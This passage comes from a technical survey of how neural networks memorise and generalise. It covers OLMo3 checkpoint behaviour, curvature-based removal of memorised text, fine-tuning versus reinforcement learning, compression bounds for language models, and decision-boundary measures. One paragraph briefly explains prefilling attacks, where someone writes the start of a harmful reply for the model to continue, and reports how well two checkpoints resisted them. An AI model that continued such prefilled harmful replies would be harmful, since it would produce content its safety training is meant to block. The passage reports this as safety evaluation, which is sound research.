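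Accuracy can also exaggerate a gradual change, since a small shift in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the jumps remained when Wen and colleagues measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. Badly formatted output couldn't explain the jumps either, because most of the tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers rather than requiring the model to write one. Undertraining is also an unlikely cause, since the models had trained on 9 to 90 times the compute-optimal amount of text. The text was in random order, so the jumps don't reflect a planned change in the training data.

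Another possibility was that the parameters were bouncing around a good solution, as they often do during training. Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one more step, and its answers hardly changed, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them. The single-step test is less convincing than the averaging test because twenty billion tokens make up many training steps, and changes that are negligible in one step could still add up.

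Wen and colleagues' proposed explanation is that different circuits, meaning groups of parameters that together carry out a computation, compete for a model's limited capacity. Some circuits copy shallow patterns and form early in training, while others carry out the general rule. The text in each stretch of training may therefore determine which circuits produce the model's answers.

One experiment tested the role of data by continuing to train an OLMo3 32B checkpoint on each of three selections of pretraining text. With randomly chosen text, accuracy on the test with successive answers kept jumping. Text from stretches of the original run that had favoured the shallow pattern made the model settle on that pattern, and text from stretches that had favoured the rule made it settle on the rule. This is good evidence that the data matter, but it covers only one test, which was also used to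 select the text, and it doesn't show that the proposed circuits exist.

The word "mode" may also suggest more unity than there is, because a model usually switches between memorising and generalising at different times on different tasks. A checkpoint that did well with flipped labels on one dataset often did badly on another. Across checkpoints, the correlation between two sets of film reviews was 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. The correlation was high for paraphrases of the same dataset and tended to be higher in larger models.

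### Choosing a checkpoint that generalises

Even so, a few checkpoints did consistently well or badly. Wen and colleagues picked a good one and a bad one from OLMo3 32B, at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, and gave both the same further training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

They also fine-tuned both checkpoints on 50,000 general examples, 1,000 of which concerned safety, and tried prefilling attacks, in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for resisting these attacks and the later one 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both measures than checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage on selected data. The additional training did improve performance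 on material similar to the training data, so a developer who chooses the earlier checkpoint gives up that improvement.

This is one of the few direct demonstrations that a test other than ordinary accuracy can help choose a better model, but it is small. Wen and colleagues chose two extreme checkpoints from one model and compared them with a few others, which doesn't show how often the method would work. They used only supervised fine-tuning for the mathematics. In the first version of the work, from May 2026, they report that they also tried reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning quickly became too short. They also tested whether measures of a model's complexity could identify the good checkpoints, with inconsistent results.

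### Separating recitation from reasoning

If memorised text and general skills use different parts of a network, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using loss curvature, which describes how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in a given direction.

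For a single memorised passage, the loss curves sharply along some directions in weight space, because a small change to the weights in those directions stops the model from reproducing the passage. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature mostly disappears in an average over many passages. Directions that many inputs rely on still have high curvature in the average. Merullo and colleagues therefore estimated the average curvature over about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest directions from three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

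Before the edit, the model could complete almost every passage in a collection of memorised training text. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. The effect on other tasks depended on how much they rely on stored details:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
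| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The separation is useful but incomplete. The edit impaired recall of rare facts, such as who runs a particular company, much more than recall of common ones. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, or arithmetic may depend on a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. The edit damages both memorised sums and mechanisms of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

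### Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

How developers train a model after pretraining also affects what it learns. Chu and colleagues made the best-known claim about this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and RL for reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model for reaching the right result in an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules or appearance of the task.

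In one navigation test, the model trained with absolute directions, such as north, and then had to use relative ones, such as left. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while more fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, across all the changed tasks, fine-tuning lowered performance by 8% to 80% and reinforcement learning raised it by 3% to 61%. Chu and colleagues still fine-tuned their models before applying reinforcement learning, because this kept the format of the answers stable.

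*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives the claim some theoretical support by analysing the task of finding a path through a network of points. Fine-tuning teaches the model which next point most often appears with a given position and destination, so the model can't join two known stretches of path unless a training example does.

Later studies attribute more of the failure to how people fine-tune models. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the failure and found that the models followed altered instructions well early in fine-tuning but soon stopped doing so. Every training example had used the same prompt template. The paper's explanation is that the models learned to connect the fixed wording with particular actions and no longer took account of what the instructions meant. If so, the 1.3% score resulted from a shortcut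 learned from uniform data.

The fine-tuning loss may also contribute. The loss for a token with probability p is −log p, and a small change in p changes it by −1/p times as much, so a token with a probability of 1% gets 50 times the weight of one with a probability of 50%. A few unlikely tokens can then dominate training. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* describes a method that multiplies the loss by p to cancel this effect. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.68% to 2.48%, while the corrected loss raised it to 8.56%. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the two methods differ by about two problems.

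*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, supervised fine-tuning generalises to new prompts if the methods those prompts require were common enough in the training data. In the same model, reinforcement learning generalises without this condition. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which fine-tuning generalised just as well as reinforcement learning when the training used good examples of written reasoning and made several passes over them.

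Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also affect each other. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning before reinforcement learning mainly helps weak base models and can harm strong ones. Early fine-tuning checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones, even if the later ones score higher before it begins. The survey also reports that some gains from more elaborate combinations were due to bugs in the training software. Once researchers fixed these bugs, simple fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best.

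Chu and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to be wary of long fine-tuning on uniform examples, but it doesn't apply to all fine-tuning. Developers can't tell from the training method alone whether a model has memorised its examples.

### When memorisation is harmless

Memorisation doesn't harm generalisation if the model still applies the right rule to new inputs. Many facts can't be worked out from a rule. For example, a model that correctly names a company's chief executive without looking it up must have memorised the name. Merullo and colleagues' edit made the model worse at such questions, which is a reason not to remove as much memorised material as possible.

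Models sometimes complete passages from their training data because the text is predictable, not because they memorised it. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they could complete the rest. When the training set was large enough, the models completed these passages about as often as ones they had never trained on.

Memorised errors are more likely to do harm. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The network memorised most of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images was 67.0%, compared with 77.2% for a network trained without them. Removing the flattest directions raised accuracy on new images to 71.7%. The network also classified 66.5% of the mislabelled training images correctly, up from 10.5%. It had evidently learned enough to recognise most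 of these images, but the memorised labels had overridden what it had learned.

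## Can a formula predict or bound the generalisation gap?

A held-out test uses up examples and becomes unreliable if its questions leak into the training data, so researchers have looked for formulas that need only the trained model and its training data. Some formulas give an upper bound on the generalisation gap, which a theorem guarantees will hold with a stated probability. Others are generalisation measures, such as the overall size of the parameters, which are meant to be larger in models with larger gaps. These measures have no guarantee, so researchers can only find out whether they work by experiment.

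### How a short description limits the gap

The most successful bounds for large networks rely on compression. Suppose someone picks a classifier h before seeing the n training examples, which come independently from one source. Its training error is then as trustworthy as a held-out score, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it is misleading:

probability that R(h) > r(h) + t is at most e^(−2nt²)

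In practice, training picks the classifier after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every classifier that training might have picked. To achieve this, we divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among all of them. We choose a code in advance that describes each classifier as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A classifier with a description of C bits gets the share δ × 2^(−C). For codes of this kind the shares add up to at most δ, so the chance that the guarantee fails for any classifier at all is also at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to each classifier's share and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

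R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The square root is the penalty for complexity. With 10 million examples and δ = 5%, a classifier that fits into 1 million bits, or 125 kilobytes, has a penalty of about 0.19. If its training error is 5%, its expected error is at most 24%. At 100 million bits the penalty is 1.9. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 35 examples for each bit of description.

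The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, which helps it account for the random-label experiment that older theories couldn't explain. A network that reproduces random labels in ten classes has to contain about 3.3 bits for each label, so its penalty is at least 1.07 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network of the same size that has learned from true labels may have a much shorter description.

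### Guarantees for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first informative bounds for language-model pretraining. The inequality needs a loss with a limited range, but −log₂ p grows without limit as p approaches zero. They therefore mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over its vocabulary, which gets a small weight α. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is at most about 19 bits. The penalty is multiplied by the range of the loss, which is also roughly 19.

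The other problem was the length of the description. Their method, SubLoRA, shortens it by leaving the random starting parameters unchanged and training only a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the network. The model can then be rebuilt from the random seed and the list. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, this guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. But the compressed model's measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

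These bounds treat each document as one example, because the tokens within a document are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, using a version of the inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. With up to 1.2 trillion examples, the description of the model can be far longer. Training therefore no longer needs to change, and it is enough to quantise the trained model, storing each parameter with fewer bits.

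| Model | Unit counted as an example | Compression | Guaranteed loss, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Document | Quantisation only | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Document | SubLoRA | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Token | Quantisation only | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Token | Quantisation only | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Token | 2 bits per parameter | 4.28 | 14.97 |
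| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Token | 2 bits per parameter | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The guarantee for GPT-2 is nontrivial, since simpler models get a weaker one. Lotfi and colleagues calculated the same kind of bound for models that predict each token from a table of the preceding tokens, and the best was 10.5 bits.

But the table also shows why these bounds are unsuitable for choosing a model. The larger LLaMA2 models predicted the training text better but have weaker guarantees. At 2 bits per parameter, the description grows from about 14 billion to 140 billion bits, which raises the penalty from roughly 0.06 to 0.20 before it is multiplied by the range of the loss. Lotfi and colleagues report a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, but for an estimate of the expected loss rather than for their bound on it. The bound gets worse as GPT-2 gets larger.

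### Bounds that improve with size

Later work has partly removed this disadvantage of large models. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models whose size and amount of training text make the best use of a given amount of computation. The ratio of parameters to training tokens stays constant as these models grow. Larger models also have a loss that varies less from token to token, and quantisation harms them less, so a bound that accounts for this variation becomes tighter with size.

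The tightest bounds for models with billions of parameters come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They describe how to retrain a model instead of listing its parameters:

1. A student model generates random candidate texts, using a known seed so that anyone can generate the same ones.
2. A teacher model, which trains on real data, picks a candidate in such a way that its choices follow the teacher's own distribution.
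3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that text.

Replaying these choices rebuilds the student without the teacher or the real data. If the two models' distributions match, the first candidate is suitable and the choice adds almost nothing to the code's length. Otherwise it adds approximately the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Finding the candidates could take far too long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without constructing it.

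The code came to about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit quantisation, even assuming quantisation does no harm, and they get tighter as models grow. The code also predicts that models gradually overfit when they make several passes over the same data. But the bounds apply to the student, a close copy of the teacher, rather than to the teacher itself.

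*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended the approach to models that learn from automatically checked answers. The bound requires a description of only the change from the base model. The researchers trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting very few parameters. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. The students kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

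This is good evidence that some of the gain from reinforcement learning carries over to new questions of the same kind. But the argument requires the base model to be independent of the training questions. If those questions had leaked into its pretraining data, the description of the change would leave out whatever the base model had already memorised, and the guarantee would no longer follow.

Researchers have also tried other ways to describe a model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses instead of its parameters. Its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits per token, much weaker than the token-based bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the theory to prompts optimised by an algorithm. Even a short prompt needs an efficient encoding. At 15.6 bits per token, for example, a 100-token prompt takes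 1,560 bits, which gives a penalty of about 0.74 with 1,000 examples. If a language model can predict the prompt well enough to encode it in 300 bits, the penalty falls to 0.32.

### Why the bounds do not cover new kinds of input

The derivation compares training examples only with new examples from the same source, so the bound doesn't limit the error on examples from other sources. In the example of cows on grass, a classifier that detects grass may have a shorter description than one that recognises cows. It would then have a lower bound, even though it fails when the cows are on a beach.

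The token-based bound is even narrower, covering fresh next tokens after passages from the training text but not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues point out that many different words can follow most passages, so a model can't get a good bound just by memorising the next tokens in the training text.

Zhu and colleagues show that the formula can cover a new source if developers have n′ labelled examples from it that they didn't use to choose the model. This amounts to a held-out test on the new source, and the description length drops out of the formula. For a single model whose answers are fixed, the penalty becomes √(ln(1/δ)/2n′), or about 0.04 with 1,000 examples.

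By the same calculation, testing on 10,000 unused questions from the original source gives a penalty of about 0.012, much smaller than most compression bounds can achieve. Bounds are therefore more useful for explaining why large networks can generalise than for estimating how well a particular one does.

### Norms, sharpness and PAC-Bayes quantities

Generalisation measures are meant to rank models by how well they generalise, without guaranteeing a bound on the gap. The simplest is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared parameters. It can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, a network with two parameters and output a × max(0, bx) computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 0.1 and b = 10, but the norm is about 1.4 in the first case and about 10 in the second. The path norm avoids this problem by multiplying the parameters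 along each route from input to output, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared products. It is 1 in both cases.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The idea is that a solution whose loss stays low under small changes doesn't depend on fine details of the training data. But raw sharpness, like the parameter norm, can differ between networks that compute the same function. Adding 0.1 to a raises the output by 10% in the network with a = 1 and doubles it in the one with a = 0.1. Adaptive versions therefore change each parameter in proportion to its size.

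PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") connects the two ideas. It starts with a prior P, a distribution over models that someone fixes before seeing the data. The bound then applies to a model drawn at random from another distribution, Q, which may depend on the data. In the penalty, KL(Q‖P) replaces C ln 2. If P and Q add random noise of standard deviation σ to the initial parameters w₀ and the trained parameters w respectively, then

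KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ²

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. The penalty is small if training moved the parameters only a short way (a norm) and the model still fits its data under strong noise (low sharpness). Researchers often use such quantities as measures even when the bound itself is vacuous.

### How well do the measures rank models?

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known comparison in 2019. They evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks, according to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their main score was based on Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. They calculated this while varying one training setting at a time, then averaged the results. Two measures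 that combine sharpness with a norm scored 0.360 and 0.398. A measure that scores 0.398 orders about 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

A measure can also get a good rank correlation for an uninteresting reason. Suppose deeper networks happen to have smaller gaps. A measure that merely reflects depth will then look successful, although it adds nothing for someone who already knows how deep each network is. PGDL (Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning), a 2020 competition that became a benchmark, was designed to avoid rewarding such measures. Its score is based on conditional mutual information:

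score = 100 × I(M; G | S) / H(G | S)

For a pair of networks, M indicates which has the higher value of the measure, and G indicates which has the larger gap. S is a set of known training settings, such as depth. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about G that remains once S is known, and I(M; G | S) is the part of that uncertainty that M removes. The benchmark uses the choice of settings that gives the lowest score, so a measure that only reflects depth gets 0. A perfect measure gets 100.

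A measure can be right most of the time and still score low. If either network is equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that is right 70% of the time whatever the settings removes only 0.12 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. It therefore scores 12.

### Measures that change when the model does not

A measure with a good average score can also change greatly for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed one training setting at a time. With a standard optimiser, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell as they grew. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, reduced it to about 0.1, and it no longer moved consistently in one direction as the training set grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought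 the path norm back above 100,000, but the test error barely changed.

They also prove that, for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights grow much larger under one of them. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will then give different values for two networks that behave identically.

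One PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the networks' test errors differed widely. A measure can therefore be stable because it fails to capture something important.

Zhang and Louis make a related criticism of an earlier compression bound for image networks. Most of the bound's numerical value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to its test error. The complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data. The SubLoRA bound for GPT-2 has a similar weakness, since the bound was 12.12 bits and the compressed model's held-out loss was already 10.53 bits. Such bounds are valid, but they mostly reflect how much compression damaged the model.

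Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the choice of optimiser can affect what a network learns. They object to large changes in a measure when the predictions and test error stay almost the same. They want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it responds to small changes in training settings, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting after the network fits its training data.

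Their preferred alternative is the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. In their tests, a bound based on this probability ranked the datasets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training sets grew. But they estimate the probability with a Gaussian process that stands in for the architecture, so the bound is the same for any two networks with that architecture and training data, and can't help a developer choose between them.

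### Using sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier measures lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into one number. They kept the two separate and compared networks in pairs, predicting that one would have the smaller generalisation gap only if it was lower on both. Their score is the share of predictions that were wrong, so guessing would give about 50%.

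They tried four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The table uses a sharpness measure based on the average effect of random changes to the parameters. Small changes are close to zero, while large ones have a standard deviation equal to half of each parameter's size. The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, before they are converted to probabilities.

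| Networks compared | Small changes + parameter norm | Large changes + parameter norm | Large changes + function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation layers | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without normalisation layers | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet without normalisation layers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Four architectures mixed | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |

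The right-hand column is much more encouraging than the 2019 results, apart from the failure on WideResNet. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, though, because Kendall's correlation counts every pair, while this test leaves out pairs where the two measures disagree.

Part of the function norm's success may come from predicting overconfidence rather than the number of errors. Cheng and colleagues kept only networks with a very low training loss, so the gap in loss is almost the same as the test loss. Networks with larger outputs tend to be more confident, and a confident mistake adds more to the loss. Comparing the same measures with the gap in accuracy would help to test this explanation.

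Other measures work only under particular conditions. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1976 formula that estimates the gap from the curvature of the loss and the variation in its gradient between examples. Across more than 5,000 image networks, the estimates correlated well with the gap for those that behave almost like models with fixed features, as very wide networks tend to do. The correlation disappeared when the features changed substantially during training, as they often do in practice.

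Even so, the formula helped choose models. Developers often try many training settings and stop runs early if their validation loss looks unpromising. Naganuma and colleagues found that stopping runs based on their formula instead was less likely to eliminate one that would have turned out well.

### Do complexity measures identify the best language-model checkpoints?

These comparisons all used image classifiers. Wen and colleagues tested five formulas on the OLMo3 checkpoints whose answers had switched between following shallow patterns and following the intended rule. Most measure how varied a model's internal activations or gradients are. One is the effective rank, which is about 4 if the activations vary equally in four directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. If simpler solutions generalise better, checkpoints with a low effective rank should do better on the tests.

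The May 2026 version reports each formula's correlation with the probability of correct answers at the layer where that correlation was strongest. Averaged over 14 datasets, these correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54. A random baseline achieved 0.4, because the best of many layers will look good by chance, so the formulas did little better than the baseline. The September 2026 version by Wen and colleagues moves the test to an appendix and reports a range of 0.35 to 0.56 with the same baseline, so some results were no better than chance.

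The direction of the relationship was also inconsistent. On one dataset, the correlation between the effective rank of the activations and success was +0.65 at one layer and −0.67 at another. Even within a single layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have a high or low rank.

Wen and colleagues conclude that a good solution can be simple or complex. This doesn't contradict the compression bounds, because effective rank and description length are different measures and the bounds don't cover prompts designed to mislead a model. But it means a developer can't make practical use of effective rank without first running the tests, because they wouldn't know which layer to measure or whether to look for a high or low value.

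## How can a decision boundary in thousands of dimensions be examined?

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same boundary even if their parameter norms are very different, so measures of the boundary avoid one weakness of measures based on the weights. The boundary is also intuitively connected to overfitting, because a network that has memorised a few mislabelled photographs must bend its boundary around each of them, and those bends may put similar new photographs on the wrong side. If researchers could find such bends using only the training data, they could detect overfitting without a test set.

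### Why nobody can map the whole boundary

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define the boundary as the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the highest score. If fᵢ(x) is the score that the network gives to class i for input x, the boundary is

B = {x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) = the highest of all the scores, for some i ≠ j}

An image lies on the decision boundary when two or more classes tie for the highest score, as with 0.45 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.10 for ship. An image with scores of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 is not on the boundary, because ship alone has the highest score.

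The decision boundary normally has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it is a curve when the inputs are points on a plane. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input space has 3,072 dimensions and the boundary has 3,071. A grid used to map the boundary, with 100 points along each axis, would have 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100³⁰⁷², or 10⁶¹⁴⁴, for CIFAR-10.

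Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko describe another obstacle in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (2026): distances between random points become nearly equal in high dimensions. The distance between two random points in a square with sides of length 1 averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 3,072-dimensional cube, the average is about 22.6, but the standard deviation is still only 0.24. Methods that reconstruct a shape by linking neighbouring points then struggle to tell neighbours from other points, since the nearest point is almost as far away as the farthest. Distances between real photographs vary more. The largest distance between two CIFAR-10 training images is about 11 times the smallest.

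Most of the input space is also uninteresting. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues prove in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022) that a network whose output varies smoothly enough gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels. When they shuffled the pixels of real photographs and examined the space between the shuffled images, they found only large, smooth regions. Researchers have therefore had to develop ways of examining the boundary near real data, and there are now several.

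### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. It is too hard to calculate exactly for a large network, but gradients give an estimate. Suppose the network gives the correct class i a higher score than class j. The answer changes when the difference between the scores reaches zero, and the gradient shows how fast the difference can shrink as the input changes. This gives

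margin ≈ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

where ∇ stands for the gradient and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector. If the scores differ by 2 and the bottom line is 4, the estimated margin is 0.5.

The estimate is exact only if the scores keep changing at the same rate all the way to the boundary. An algorithm called DeepFool corrects for this by searching for the smallest change to the input that alters the answer:

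1. Apply the formula to every other class and choose the one whose boundary seems nearest.
2. Move the input some of the way towards that boundary.
3. Recalculate the gradients at the new point, and repeat until the total distance settles.

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, tested margins on the 550 image classifiers in the eight tasks of the PGDL benchmark. For each network they averaged the margins of up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, then compared the networks' ranking by margin with their ranking by test accuracy. The rank correlation averaged only 0.24, and on two tasks the networks with larger margins tended to be slightly less accurate. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that margins do predict generalisation in simpler comparisons, where the networks differ only in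 the width of their layers.

The result was probably poor because the nearest boundary point is often irrelevant. In MNIST, a common collection of handwritten digits, the pixels at the edge of every image are black. Brightening a few of them may change a network's answer, but no test image has bright pixels there. Mouton and colleagues therefore restricted the search to the directions in which the training images vary most, using between three and eight for each dataset. These "constrained margins" had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with test accuracy, compared with 0.51 for margins measured in the network's first hidden layer.

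A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers used directions in which the images vary less, the correlation fell, and on one task it became negative. But constrained margins did worse than ordinary margins on a task in which the networks had no normalisation layers, scoring 0.23 against 0.36. They are also poor at comparing networks of different depths. On another task, networks with two convolutional layers showed a different relationship between margin and accuracy from networks with six.

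A measure that predicts accuracy isn't necessarily a good training target. Mouton and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained networks to have larger margins. The margins grew, but test accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Finding boundary points between two examples

Bisection also finds boundary points without gradients. If the network correctly classifies a training image of a cat and one of a dog, the straight line between them must cross the boundary. Classifying the midpoint shows which half contains a crossing, and eight such halvings locate it to within 1/256 of the line's length.

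Guan and Loew (2020) used this method in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* to score the complexity of a boundary. They collected crossing points that lie close together and measured how evenly these spread over different directions. The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they spread equally in every direction. Among three networks trained to tell cats from dogs, the more accurate ones had lower median scores (0.873 at 73.0% test accuracy, 0.889 at 62.6% and 0.897 at 58.3%).

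However, three networks with different architectures are weak evidence, and the score doesn't really measure bends. In 30 dimensions, points spread evenly over a flat boundary occupy 29 directions, which gives a score of log 29 / log 30, or 0.99. Guan and Loew also note that a complicated boundary can get a low score if the points miss its bends.

*Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020), written for the PGDL competition, defines complexity differently, by how quickly the number of pairs of points classified differently grows as the distance between them increases. The measure beat a simple baseline on one of the two tasks reported and lost to it on the other, so an intuitive idea of complexity is evidently not enough to make a useful measure.

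### Counting regions on a plane through three images

Somepalli and colleagues looked at flat slices of the input space that pass through real images. This also gives a number, called fragmentation, in the following way:

1. Choose three training images, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The plane through them consists of the blends x₁ + a(x₂ − x₁) + b(x₃ − x₁), where a and b can be any numbers.
2. Give the network about 2,500 evenly spaced blends from the area around the three images, and record its answers.
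3. Count the connected regions in which the answer stays the same.
4. Repeat this for several hundred planes and take the average.

If all three images show cars, a network that classifies every point on the plane as "car" has a fragmentation of 1. Each island classified as "truck" or "ship" adds 1.

Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels wrong. They varied the width from 1 to 64, the normal size. Test error followed the double descent curve and peaked at a width of 10, roughly where the network can just fit its training data. Near that width, the planes broke up into many small regions, even around correctly labelled images. Very narrow and very wide networks had a few large, smooth regions. This fits Belkin and colleagues' explanation of double descent, that when a network can just fit its training data,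 the only solution is usually erratic.

The small regions also moved when the researchers retrained a network with a different random seed, but the regions of wide networks mostly stayed in place. Even so, two normal-sized ResNet-18 networks with about 95% test accuracy agreed on only 84% of the points on these planes.

Lei and colleagues measured agreement between repeated training runs on more realistic inputs, using 100,000 artificial images that resemble the training data. Across three architectures and several training methods, networks whose runs agreed more often also had higher test accuracy. Part of this relationship is expected, because when two runs disagree on an input, at least one must be wrong. High agreement does not guarantee good generalisation, because both runs may have learned the same shortcut.

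In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) confirmed that fragmentation follows the double descent curve, using a different network and random labels on 10% of the training images. Fragmentation also rose and fell with validation error during training, although they calculated it from training images alone. The overall size of the weights changed smoothly with network width and had no peak where fragmentation did, so fragmentation was not just a side effect of large weights.

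They then tested fragmentation on PGDL, where the networks differ in more than width. They also tried two variants that measure area instead of counting regions. All three images on each plane came from the same class. One variant is the share of the plane covered by regions that contain none of the three images, and the other is the share that the network assigns to a class other than theirs. The table gives the PGDL scores, from 0 to 100, with separate averages for the four development tasks, which researchers may use to refine a measure, and the four test tasks.

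| Measure | Development tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation (number of regions) | 15.9 | 17.0 |
| Share of plane in regions without any of the three images | 19.7 | 25.9 |
| Share of plane assigned to a different class | 20.0 | 25.9 |
| Winning method in the original competition | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Constrained margins | 29.5 | 27.3 |

The area-based variants probably do better because counting regions gives a tiny region the same weight as one that covers a third of the plane. The winning method combined two signs of good generalisation: how tightly each class clusters inside the network and how accurately the network classifies blended training images.

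If a measure were equally reliable in every comparison, a score of 17 would mean it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, and a score of 27 about 80%. But these scores are averages, and some measures failed on individual tasks. On one task with CIFAR-10 networks, fragmentation had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the generalisation gap, so networks with more regions tended to generalise slightly better. Constrained margins did very well on the same task.

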